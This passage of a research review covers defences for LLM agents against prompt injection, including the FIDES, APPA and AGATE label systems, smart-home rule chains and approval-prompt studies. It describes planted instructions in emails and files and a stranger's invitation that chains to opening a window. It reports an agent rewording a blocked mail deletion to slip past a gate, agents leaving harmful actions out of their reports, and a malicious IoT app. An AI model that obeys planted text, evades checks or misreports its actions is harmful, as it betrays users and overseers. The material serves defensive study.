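Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. An action with real consequences needs a trusted label. A message may go only to people allowed to read everything in it.

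With these rules alone, an agent would be nearly useless after reading its first email, because the email would make its whole context untrusted. So when a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the agent's context, FIDES stores the data under a name, such as "email 1 body", and shows the agent only the name. The agent can pass the name to another tool without reading the data. It can also ask a second, isolated model without tools a question about the data, and can limit the answer to yes or no.

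### The stranger's invitation, with labels

One of Costa and colleagues' examples is almost the household's standing task: read the latest emails and, if one of them asks for a meeting, add it to the calendar. The stranger's invitation would go through FIDES like this:

1. The agent reads the new mail. FIDES labels the invitation untrusted and hides its text.
2. The agent has the isolated model check whether the hidden text is an invitation. The answer can only be yes or no.
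3. The agent looks at the answer, which is yes.
4. The isolated model extracts the title, time and place, which FIDES stores under another name, still untrusted and still hidden.
5. The agent calls the calendar tool and passes it the name of the stored details.

If the invitation also contained a planted instruction to delete the resident's other appointments, only the isolated model would read it, not the agent. The isolated model cannot delete anything, so at worst it would return a false title or time.

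The word "home" is another matter, and its fate depends on the policy for the calendar tool:

| What has to be trusted | The stranger's invitation | A genuine invitation |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to create an event | Copied with "home", so the heater comes on | Copied in full |
| The decision and the place | Copied only if the agent leaves the place blank | Also loses its place |
| The decision and all the details | Not copied | Not copied |

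Strictly speaking, even the decision depends on the stranger, who caused the "yes" in step 3. Costa and colleagues would let a policy accept this, because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack. That is a good argument for planted instructions, which need room for a sentence, but not for a stored rule that reacts to one word. If the agent limited the place to "home", "office" or "other", the answer would be too short to contain an instruction but could still turn on the heater.

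The option in the middle row of the table would protect the household, but only someone who knew about Rule 1 would choose it, as with a Progent policy.

### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the same collection of tasks with planted instructions that Progent's developers used. With GPT-4o and no protection, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data without enforcing policies reduced this to 21, and enforcing them reduced it to zero.

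The zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring counted as successes against the protected version. The researchers removed them after reading the records. Across the planners they tested, the removed cases included calls that a policy had blocked, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that only altered text. Attacks of the last kind can still matter to a user who receives a false summary. The researchers also marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so the labels relied on advance knowledge of where the attacks would be, which would not be available in real use.

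Enforcing the policies had a high price in unfinished work. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the policies in place, the ordinary agent's average task completion rate across the four areas falls from about 84% to 42%, while FIDES reaches 50%. Hiding data therefore recovers 8 of the 42 percentage points lost. Some of the remaining loss occurred because GPT-4o often confused the names of hidden values. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

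A better model can't recover all of the loss. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to block. Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks require the agent to decide what to do based on what it reads, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The yes-or-no questions in the walkthrough were designed for such tasks, but the tested version left them out, so the figures don't measure how much those questions would help.

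In one task that FIDES completed, a user asked the agent to change a password if a recent payment looked suspicious. The agent could see payment amounts and dates but not the hidden descriptions. It decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. This broke no policy, and AgentDojo counted it as correct.

### Why labels only get stricter

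Whenever an agent reads something without hiding it, the label on its context can stay the same or become stricter. It can't relax, because the overlap of two sets is never larger than either of them, and the lower of two trust levels is never higher than either. Here is a morning with an agent that reads its data directly:

| What the agent has just read | Who may receive what it writes | Trust |
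|---|---|---|
| The resident's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| The resident's private calendar | Only the resident | Trusted |
| A stranger's invitation | Only the resident | Untrusted |

A lenient policy treats a release as intentional if nothing untrusted has influenced it. Under this policy, the agent could still email today's schedule to the resident's boss after the second row, but not after the third. The same request that worked at nine o'clock fails at ten because of an unrelated email, and further reading can't fix it. A label with five possible readers and two trust levels can drop at most six times (5 + 2 − 1) before it reaches the bottom, where the agent can do little except start again with an empty context.

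Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, treat this as the main reason why labels are hard to use in practice. Their system, published in July, also blocks calls that break a policy, but it then searches for a permitted way to continue. It has four kinds of route:

- The agent completes a missing step that the policy requires first.
- An authority, which can be a person or a program, approves this exact call once. The agent's label stays as it was, so the approval doesn't carry over to the next call.
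- A trusted program changes the data, for instance by removing personal details, or works out a label for data that had none.
- The agent opens a temporary copy of itself, called a branch, to read the risky material. Only the branch's label gets stricter, and the agent discards the branch afterwards.

In the paper's example, a support agent has to read a public web page and then update an internal database. A branch reads the page and may return only a ticket number, a severity and a component, the last two each chosen from a fixed list. The main agent never sees the page, so it keeps its access to the database. APPA also evaluates each call by the label it would produce. Otherwise, a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it in one step would pass the check, because the agent had read nothing confidential beforehand.

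A branch could read the stranger's invitation in the same way and return a time and a place from a fixed list, which would include "Home". Kravchenko and colleagues say that a hijacked branch can still pick a false value that the list allows, and that whoever sets up the system has to decide whether to trust such values.

### Newer tests

Kravchenko and colleagues used 24 tasks from AgentThreatBench, a newer collection than AgentDojo, and 20 long office scenarios called Bench-Corp. They did not use AgentDojo because current leading models resist its planted instructions without any protection. In half of the runs, they also encouraged the models to follow instructions found in documents, to test whether the monitor still works once the model has been fooled. Under those conditions, attacks on unprotected or permissive versions in AgentThreatBench succeeded 40% to 69% of the time.

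No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs with APPA, and the agents completed between 64% and 91% of their tasks, depending on the model and the test. The recovery routes account for much of this task completion. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, the agent completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks, compared with 56.5% without branches and 35% without the suggested routes.

The 1,320 runs repeat only 44 different tasks, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 1,320 different tasks would be. If 7% of all such tasks were vulnerable to these attacks, a random sample of 44 would still include no vulnerable tasks about 4% of the time (0.93⁴⁴ ≈ 0.04).

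The same tests included two versions of FIDES, which did much worse than in its own paper. When the models were encouraged to follow planted instructions, between 5% and 31% of attacks in AgentThreatBench succeeded. On Bench-Corp, 26% to 35% succeeded, with or without encouragement. APPA's developers set up both versions themselves, and the policies they gave FIDES did not express several of the restrictions that Bench-Corp tests, such as doing something exactly once. The comparison is therefore little help in judging which design is better, but it does show that a label system protects only the routes its policies cover. In one version, nothing checked the path from the agent's memory to the user, and most of the attacks through memory succeeded.

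### Tracing copied text

Labels inside one agent's context are lost if the agent saves text to a file and another session later reads it. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a gate that keeps its own records across an agent's operations. For each call, the gate checks who authorised the action and where the data in the call came from.

Authorisation can come only from the operator's settings or from a real approval in the agent's software. A sentence in a document such as "the user has approved all refunds" authorises nothing. An approval covers one exact request and by default expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

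AGATE traces data by storing fingerprints of whole values and of 12-character passages from the material an agent reads, and looking for them in what the agent later sends. In one scenario, a maintenance guide tells the agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. The value is actually a password, and whoever controls the address can read it. Reading a file and updating a record are both routine, but AGATE could link them because the same text appears in both. The researchers ran this attack without AGATE and then explained how the gate could catch it, so the example illustrates the design but does not count as a blocked attack.

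There is little evidence that AGATE stops attacks. In a test of 12 business scenarios, the call the attacker wanted appeared in all of them on a platform where AGATE could only record calls, and in two on a platform where it could block them. But the platforms also differed in other ways, and one of the two calls turned out to be legitimate. In the other, AGATE blocked a request to delete mail permanently, but the agent reworded it, and the new version went through because it no longer matched the stored text. The deletion was simulated. An agent can also break the match unintentionally by paraphrasing or translating text.

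Matching text also blocks legitimate work, which often involves copying. AGATE refused at least one operation in six of 11 harmless file tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute five of the eight refusals to legitimate reuse of content and two to similar file names. They did not measure how many tasks failed as a result.

The household's agent copies invitations word for word, so AGATE would probably detect the stranger's text on its way into the calendar. If the settings make the calendar a protected destination, AGATE blocks every invitation. Otherwise, it lets the stranger's invitation through.

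### Heat carries no label

Suppose the calendar did store the label marking the event as untrusted. When Rule 1 fires on the home platform on Thursday at two, it would have to read that label, which an ordinary stored rule doesn't do. Even if it did, and the platform recorded that an untrusted event had turned on the heater, that record wouldn't reach Rule 2. The heater warms the air, and Rule 2 receives only a reading of 28°C from the resident's own thermometer, with nothing to link it to the stranger.

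IoTGuard has this blind spot, although it uses labels as well as device policies. It would block an applet that unlocks a door when anyone checks in online with a certain hashtag, because the check-in is untrusted. But it labels every event from the home's own devices as trusted, including temperature readings, and its graph has no arrow from a heater to a thermometer. Balliu and colleagues describe an accident nearly the same as the household's, triggered when the user leaves work. They recommend tracking data to guard against dishonest applet makers, but for unintended interactions between apps they suggest making users aware of them and analysing the programs.

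The delay is also a problem, because the agent finishes days before the heater comes on. Zhang and colleagues saw this on a smaller scale when their records did not include an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after a tool had finished.

A device monitor doesn't need the missing label because it checks the window itself, but it depends on other sensors that physical effects can fool. Ding and colleagues demonstrated this with IoTSafe, the system behind the test apartment described earlier, using a policy that no window may open when nobody is home. Acting as an attacker, they started a robot vacuum. A motion sensor detected the robot, an app concluded that someone was home, and a heater then raised the temperature until another app opened the window. IoTSafe had found the link between the robot and the sensor by testing the devices, so it could suggest an extra condition to ignore motion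 while the robot is running.

A monitor that waits for a bad temperature can also act too late. Cheap sensors may report only every 15 minutes, and a heater keeps giving off heat after it turns off. IoTSafe therefore predicts the temperature with a simple formula:

change in temperature = heating power × time / β

where β stands for the size of the room and how much heat its air can hold. IoTSafe estimates the values from its tests of the home. If a heater has warmed a room from 22°C to 24°C in half an hour, for example, the formula predicts 28°C in another hour, which leaves time to turn it off.

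In one trial of IoTSafe, a malicious app kept the heaters on, and the policy was to turn them off at 80°F (about 27°C). Without prediction, the command came about 11 minutes late, and the room reached 84°F (29°C), the threshold for opening the window. With prediction, IoTSafe turned the heaters off 18 minutes ahead, and the room stayed cooler. In a longer test, it predicted 49 of 55 overheated readings in advance. Ding and colleagues report 96% because they also count four warnings that came up to three minutes late.

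### Joining the two

To follow the stranger's influence all the way to the window, a monitor would need to pass a label across three gaps:

1. The agent, or the gate in front of its tools, reports that the event's details came from an untrusted email, and the calendar keeps this label with the event.
2. The home platform reads the label when Rule 1 fires and attaches it to the heater for as long as it runs.
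3. A map of the home's physical effects passes the label from the heater to the temperature reading that triggers Rule 2.

IoTGuard's graph could represent all of this if it added the agent's step and the physical arrows, since it already searches for paths from untrusted events to trusted devices. The physical arrows would have to come from tests in the actual home, because most of the links predicted from app descriptions did not exist in Ding and colleagues' apartment. A false arrow would mark readings as untrusted when the stranger never affected them, and a missing arrow would leave affected readings unmarked.

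Labels would also accumulate in the room, as they do in an agent's context. After one stranger's event, the air would stay "untrusted" until the heat had gone, and on a cold day with several visitors' meetings in the calendar, Rule 2 might never run. The monitor could avoid this by using IoTSafe's formula to subtract the heater's estimated contribution from the temperature reading, though nobody seems to have tried it. If the room is at 29°C and the heater accounts for 6 degrees, the room would be at 23°C without it, so the heater is responsible and the label should count. If the heater accounts for only half a degree, the sun would have warmed the room enough to open the window anyway. IoTSafe's average errors were between 1.0°F and 2.3°F (0.6°C to 1.3°C), which is accurate enough for the first case but not the second.

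Closing the first two gaps mainly requires companies to cooperate. The mail service, the agent, the calendar and the home platform may belong to four companies, and their access tokens don't record where the text came from. The companies would need a shared label format and a reason to respect each other's labels. They could limit the label to "untrusted" so that the home platform doesn't learn who invited the resident to meetings.

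## Can people catch a bad chain by approving or undoing actions?

Companies would have less need to share labels if the resident could make the decision. The agent or the home platform could ask for approval before an action, or the resident could undo the action afterwards. Both approaches depend on the resident understanding what each step leads to, which is hard even with ordinary rules.

### How well people read rules

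*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* describes a 2019 online study in which 153 people read ready-made rules and predicted what the rules would do. Half of the rules had a bug from one of ten classes, which involved the order of steps, timing or mistaken expectations. Bugs from most of these classes made a rule's behaviour harder to predict.

*Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether people can spot chains. It surveyed 447 smart-home users, 273 of whom looked for patterns such as loops and chains. For each pattern, participants read a definition and an example, then chose which of four sets of rules contained it. Only 37% found the chain, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, while 83% found two rules that had different triggers but the same action. People can spot a shared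 action by comparing the rules' wording, but to find a chain they have to know that one rule's action can trigger another rule.

Even so, 58% of the people who looked for the chain said the idea was easy or very easy to understand. Some probably didn't realise they had picked the wrong answer, and a resident who feels sure about a set of rules has little reason to check it.

Showing people the steps may help. Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello (2019), in *Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules*, built a tool that points out possible problems and simulates the rules step by step. In a study with 15 people, it helped them find and understand problems. But McCall and colleagues found that a full list of the events leading to a fault didn't help people repair a rule any better than naming the rule did. The two results are compatible because McCall's participants already knew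 something was wrong.

People also need to recognise that a consequence is risky. In *If This Context Then That Concern*, Saeidi, Calvert and colleagues (2022) analysed answers from 353 people, about a fifth of whom had never used an IFTTT applet. The survey covered 49 smart-home applets, all of which the researchers thought carried a privacy or security risk. Each person rated seven applets, first from a short description of the trigger and action, and again after questions about the context, such as where the device was and who could see the result.

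When participants had only the description to go on, 40.8% of their answers were "not at all concerned". After thinking about the context, every participant gave a higher rating for at least one aspect of it. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each person gave dozens of ratings and needed to raise only one, and because the questions implied that there was something to worry about.

The differences between applets are more informative. People were more concerned about applets that sent their location straight to an online service than about the others. But for an applet that sends an email whenever the thermostat switches to "away", 68% of answers were "slightly" or "not at all" concerned. Anyone who reads that email can tell the home is empty, but this takes an extra step of reasoning.

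### Prompts that show the context

*ContexIoT* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents permission prompts for SmartThings that show the user the context of an action when an app attempts it. As in the later IoTGuard, extra code in each app pauses a sensitive action, such as opening a window, and reports what triggered it and where any data came from. If the user has already decided on the same action in the same context, the system applies that decision. Otherwise, the user's phone displays the trigger and the action, and the user allows or denies it.

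In one research example, a temperature app has permission to control a window. Its advertised function is to open the window above 100°F (about 38°C), but hidden code also opens it when the home switches to "sleep" mode, so that a burglar can get in. The two triggers produce separate prompts, so a user who allows the first has not allowed the second.

ContexIoT distinguished the attack from normal behaviour in all 25 malicious or vulnerable apps that the researchers wrote. They ran 22 and checked the other three by reading the code. To count prompts, they sent random events to 283 ordinary apps until 50 events in a row produced no new prompt. The apps averaged 3.5 prompts each over their lifetime, so someone with 20 such apps would answer about 70 in total. The researchers considered this low enough to avoid annoying people or making them approve out of habit. They did not test whether people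 would read the prompts or make good decisions.

Remembering decisions keeps the number of prompts low, but it would fail in the invented household. The first time the room passes 28°C, the resident is at home and sensibly allows Rule 2 to open the window. On the stranger's Thursday, no prompt appears because the trigger and the action are the same. The context starts at the thermometer reading, so it doesn't include what warmed the room.

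Recording more context would separate the two cases but would also create more prompts. If the system distinguished three causes of heat and whether the resident was at home, Rule 2 alone could produce six prompts instead of one.

### What an agent's request leaves out

Many agents show less than ContexIoT did. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line. Some ask only whether to allow the action. Products use more informative displays, such as before-and-after comparisons, for file edits but not for individual commands.

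Even a complete description of one call can hide the chain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw data that the agent copied into it several steps earlier.

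The study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which would have broken the user's restrictions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
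| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, the user could read in a sentence above the buttons that the agent was about to send the auditor an attachment containing raw invoice data. The user still had to notice that this broke the restriction.

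Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the gain from organising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, the estimated drop in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The combined-effect prompt also made no difference to violations that depended on several linked steps, as people approved 7 out of 30 with the log and 7 out of 30 with the prompt.

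Unsafe requests would be much rarer in everyday use. Suppose one request in a hundred is unsafe and people behave as they did with the best prompt. They would have about a 76% chance of stopping the unsafe request, but would also refuse about 14 of the 99 legitimate ones. At 33 seconds each, the hundred decisions would take 55 minutes. Few people would keep that up, especially when nearly all the requests are legitimate.

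### Approval fatigue

When people get too many approval requests, they may start approving them out of habit or turn them off, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen this to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Because these were reports of problems, they can't show how often approval works.

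In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants saw prompts for actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. They approved 40.3% of these in a condition with a human in the loop, 46.1% in an automatic condition, and 66.8% when they had written their own permission policies. Participants in the last group saw only the actions that their policies had left for them to decide, so their higher approval rate doesn't show that writing a policy makes people careless.

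Overall, though, the policy group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the human-in-the-loop group among the first 94 participants analysed. The policy group had only 16 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain, with a plausible range of 10 to 40 points.

None of these figures measures how often people approve without reading. Someone can read a prompt carefully and still approve a harmful action because the prompt leaves out evidence of the harm. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with work, rather than from growing trust. Fewer prompts might help a tired user, but someone who already reads every prompt needs better information.

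Some coding agents, including Copilot CLI and Codex, let users choose between approving one action and giving broader permission for a session or longer. Broader permission saves time but can also apply in situations the user never considered. Refusing an action may not be enough either, because the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal. For example, a user who refuses to let an agent email a file may also need to stop it from sharing a link to that file.

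Letting the agent decide when to ask isn't dependable either. *PromptShield Home* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could tell real commands from other speech and text in 17 acted scenes in a home. Depending on the setup, the system asked the user in anywhere from none to all of the scenes. One model asked in most scenes, but its decision changed between repeated runs in 16 of the 17. The setup that always asked did so even before sending an alert about a real fall, when the person might not have been able to answer. The test was small, and better models might do better.

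### "Add this invitation?"

In the invented household, an agent that asks before every calendar change would show the resident something like this:

```
Add this invitation?
Project meeting, Thursday 2 pm
Place: home
```

The request looks harmless because the window is three steps away. A log of the agent's work would also show that the invitation came from a stranger. That is useful, but people often get invitations from someone new. The log would not show the heater or the window.

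The combined-effect prompt that Hossain and colleagues designed would not mention them either. It looks back at how the agent put together the data it is about to send, whereas the danger here comes from what other software will do next. To warn the resident, the prompt would need the home's rules and a map of its physical effects:

```
Add this invitation?
Project meeting, Thursday 2 pm
Place: home
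From: someone not in your contacts
This will turn on the heater on Thursday at 2 pm.
The heater may warm the room enough to open the window.
```

This is much better, but the agent may ask for approval on Monday, when nobody knows how warm the room will be on Thursday or whether the resident will be out. In a home with many rules, the list of possible effects could also get so long that the resident stops reading it.

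A better time to ask is Thursday, just before the window opens. By then, the home platform has detected that the room is hot and nobody is home, so it could display "Nobody is home. Open the window?" The resident could answer correctly without knowing about the invitation or either rule. If the resident doesn't reply, the window should stay closed.

A device monitor that enforces the resident's window policy would make even this prompt unnecessary. Approval is more useful for decisions that a simple policy can't cover, such as whether to accept a stranger's invitation to meet at the resident's home.

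### Finishing or rolling back a routine

If the resident approves the wrong action, someone may still be able to undo it. *Home, SafeHome* (2020) proposes a system for home routines, which are lists of commands that run together. One of its main properties is atomicity, an idea from databases. Either every command in a routine has its intended effect, or the system aborts the routine, rolls back its commands and tells the user.

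The other main property is that routines running at the same time must have the same combined effect as running them one after another in some order. For example, if one routine turns all the lights on and another turns them all off, the lights should end up either all on or all off.

Undoing actions can have unwanted effects. Suppose a bedtime routine locks the front door but then fails to close a jammed window. Undoing the routine would unlock the door, although most residents would probably prefer to keep it locked. McCall and colleagues describe a rule that turns off a security camera when the door unlocks. In a home with that rule, the rollback could turn off the camera too, unless the system prevented rollbacks from triggering rules.

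SafeHome's two properties would not prevent the chain in the invented household. No command in it fails, so there is nothing to roll back. The steps also happen one after another, so they do not conflict by running at the same time. To undo the chain, someone would need to decide that the result was wrong and then have a record that connected the steps.

### Which actions can an agent take back?

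Software that runs an agent can sometimes save a checkpoint, a copy of the computer's state it can return to later. Kravchenko and colleagues mention DeltaBox, Crab and ceLLMate as examples of sandboxes that provide checkpoints and isolation. Returning to a checkpoint may restore a deleted file, but it cannot remove an email from someone else's inbox. Discarding a temporary branch in Kravchenko and colleagues' own system doesn't reverse what the branch did in outside services either.

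Some actions are reversible, meaning that a later action can restore the earlier state. Others can only be compensated for, with a later action that makes up for some of the harm. The rest are irreversible.

| Action | Group | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a calendar event | Reversible until someone or something reacts to it | Delete the event | Nothing, if the user acts in time |
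| Changing a file | Reversible if there is a saved copy | Restore the copy | Any effects on people or programs that used the changed file |
| Turning on a heater | Can be compensated for | Turn it off and cool the room | The cost of the electricity |
| Paying the wrong invoice | Can be compensated for if the recipient cooperates | Ask for a refund | Delay, fees or the whole loss |
| Sending private information by email | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to delete it | The recipient has seen it |

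The group can change with time. Every command in the household chain has an opposite, but the chain gets harder to undo at each step. The resident can stop it by deleting the stranger's event before Thursday at two. After that, deleting the event does not turn off the heater, because Rule 1 only turns it on. Once the window has opened, the resident can close it, but that won't bring back anything a burglar has taken.

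Delaying an action can give the user more time to cancel it. If a mail service holds an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, the user can stop one during that time. This helps only if the user notices the harmful action in time, and agents sometimes leave such actions out of their final reports. The list of actions to review should therefore come from the services' own records, not from the agent's summary.

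### When to ask for approval

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. This would help people focus on the most important decisions. An agent could save a draft or add an event to a separate calendar without asking, as long as doing so doesn't trigger a rule, but ask before sending the draft or making a payment. None of the approval studies above tested this arrangement, so its effect on mistakes and fatigue is unknown.

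There is better evidence on what an approval prompt should include. Hossain and colleagues' results favour showing the exact action, the user's original restriction and the relevant history over a short description alone. Adding a sentence about the actions' combined effect is also promising, since people decided faster with it than with a log and may have made fewer mistakes. The approval should apply only to the action the user saw. Otherwise, an agent could change the recipient afterwards, or an attacker could hide the real question behind a harmless one, as happened with Google's added confirmations.

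If a user has already stated a clear restriction, a program should enforce it instead of asking again. Hossain and colleagues also tested their monitoring software without human reviewers. For one agent, letting the software block actions reduced the share of runs with unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%, and the agent completed only slightly fewer legitimate tasks. This result isn't directly comparable with the 24.2% of unsafe requests that people approved, because the tests were different and the software also blocked actions when it lacked evidence.

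The software detected 89.2% of the violations in its test. When it misses one, an approval prompt that relies on the same software may leave out the fact that would have led the reviewer to refuse.
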